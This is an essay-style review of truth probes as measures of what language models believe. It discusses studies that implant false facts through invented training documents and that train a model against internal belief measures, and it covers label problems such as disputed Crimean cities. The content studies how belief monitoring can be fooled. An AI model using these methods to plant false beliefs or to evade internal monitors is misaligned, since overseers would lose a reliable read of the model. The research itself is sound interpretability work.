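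A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones. Such a direction could, however, combine several separate markers of truth. Suppose the truth of city statements affects only the first number of a hidden state and the truth of ethical statements affects only the second. The direction (1, 1) would classify both kinds correctly, even though the model has two separate markers. Ying and colleagues consider this explanation because steering Llama 3.1 8B along the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the specific directions slightly strengthened it. The general direction therefore does well on the accuracy criterion for belief but poorly on the criterion of use.

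### Training a model to believe something false

If researchers implant a false belief in a model, they know what a good measure of belief should detect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with about two dozen false claims. The claims ranged in plausibility from Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 to gravity following an inverse cube law.

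They compared three ways of implanting a claim: stating it persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights directly, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the claim as true. They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in tasks that never mention it? A model that "believes" cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
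- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the claim when told to doubt it, or when another model argues against it over four turns?
- **Representation.** Do truth probes classify the claim as true?

The first two test dispositions, so this design combines both approaches to belief. Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompting and training on documents both made models use the claims in related tasks, but only the trained models usually still treated them as true under pressure. Even the trained models often rejected the most implausible claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

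An ordinary truth probe, fitted to general knowledge questions, did not distinguish prompting from training. After either one, it classified the implanted version of most claims as true and the real fact as false. Slocum and colleagues conclude from the behavioural tests that the prompted models did not genuinely believe the claims. The models may instead have believed them briefly and then revised their view, since an instruction to doubt a claim is a reason to drop it. Either way, the probe measures only what the model treats as true in the current context, and the behavioural tests are needed to show how long that lasts.

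For a stricter test, the researchers trained what they call adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 ordinary topics, and looked for a direction that separates true from false across all of them. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training data ends, and three of the five about earlier events.

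Whether or not a probe detects a difference, the result does not settle what the model believes. A detectable difference may come from the training documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text does, and Slocum and colleagues warn that such a difference does not imply disbelief. They take the claims that the probes missed to be "linearly indiscriminable" from knowledge, but with only 60 topics, the probes may have failed to find a direction that separates the two.

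Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model against such measures. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document, so that the model would accept any new fact placed in the tag. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that acted on the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

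Sutradhar and Roger used a refined version of the logit lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. The count was high when the original model processed a false fact and near zero in the fine-tuned model. Yet the fine-tuned model abandoned its facts under questioning more readily than models trained on a single fact, so belief again looked stronger by the internal measure than by behaviour. They then rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. Its scores improved, but they caution that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. The same would apply to a truth probe used as a training target.

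None of these experiments implanted values. Slocum and colleagues list normative beliefs among the things still to test.

### Six statements about one custom

The Indonesian gift custom can illustrate what is needed to distinguish a truth probe from probes that track something else. Suppose each prompt introduces Alice, who knows the custom but thinks that the law requires it and that waiting is bad manners. Suppose also that many travel websites wrongly attribute the custom to a fear of bad luck. The details about Alice, the law and the websites are invented.

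| Kind | Statement | True? | Do most people agree? | Does Alice agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Hosts in Indonesia usually open presents later. | yes | yes | yes |
| False | Hosts in Indonesia usually open presents at once. | no | no | no |
| Negated | Hosts in Indonesia do not usually open presents at once. | yes | yes | yes |
| Attributed | Alice says that the law in Indonesia makes hosts wait. | no, for the claim inside | no, for the claim inside | yes |
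| Widely believed but wrong | Hosts in Indonesia wait because opening a present at once brings bad luck. | no | yes | no |
| Evaluative | It is rude to open a present at once. | no agreed label | yes | no |

Probes for truth, common opinion and Alice's view would give the same answers to the first three statements, so a data set of such statements cannot be used to distinguish them. The negated statement does identify a probe for word association, which would label it false because "Indonesia" and "at once" rarely appear together in accounts of the custom.

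The attributed statement as a whole is true because Alice does say this, but the claim inside it is false. A probe on the last token could detect the truth of the whole statement, the truth of the claim, or whether Alice agrees with the claim, so the researcher has to decide in advance which of these the label describes.

The probe may give the bad-luck statement a high reading because it tracks common opinion, or because it tracks what the model represents as true and the model has learned the websites' mistake. To separate these explanations, researchers need misconceptions that the model demonstrably represents as false, for example because it corrects them when asked.

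The probe also gives the evaluative statement a score, but it is unclear what that score measures. Probes fitted to facts classified the ethical statements of Ying and colleagues well. Because these statements, such as "I told the jury the correct information", describe conduct that people generally approve of, the probes may respond to general acceptance as well as to factual truth.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested 16 models by applying the method of Burns and colleagues to pairs such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". As a control, they replaced "not" in negated statements with a meaningless string. This lowered the scores of the models that had separated the pairs well, so the probes in those models evidently respond to negation. But as with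 other probes for values, the statements in each pair differ in social acceptability as well as in truth, so a clear separation is weak evidence that a model believes the acceptable one.

### A city that two countries claim

Even some statements of the form "The city of [name] is in [country]" have no neutral label. Russia and Ukraine both claim Simferopol, the capital of Crimea. Russia has controlled the city since 2014, but the UN General Assembly has affirmed Ukraine's position. Herrmann and Levinstein would leave such claims out of an accuracy test because the test needs settled facts.

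Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on statements about places in Crimea, half naming Russia and half naming Ukraine, with labels that follow Ukraine's account. The researcher then trains a second probe on the same statements with labels that follow Russia's account, which reverses every label. Logistic regression treats its two labels symmetrically, so the second probe is the first with the signs of $w$ and $b$ reversed, and each has the same accuracy on held-out places when scored against its own labels. A score of 95% would show that the hidden states distinguish statements that fit one account from statements that fit the other, though the probe might be detecting only the word "Ukraine". It would not show which account the model accepts.

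In a large data set, the choice of label matters little for a different reason. Poulis and colleagues use 1,594 city statements, so changing the labels of a few disputed ones would barely move the probe's direction. With either set of labels, the probe would give nearly the same reading for "Simferopol is in Ukraine", based on what it had learned from undisputed cities. That reading could reflect the model's own view, the account more common in its training text, or how often the two names occur together.

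Researchers can separate the disputed claim from statements that are true by both countries' accounts, such as "Russia controls Simferopol" and "Ukraine claims Simferopol", and use those as ordinary test statements. They can leave the disputed sentence unlabelled and record how the probe's reading of it changes when the prompt is in Russian or Ukrainian, or quotes an official from either side. If the reading followed the language or the official, the probe would be measuring whose account the context suggests, as it did with Alice's opinion of the film reviews.
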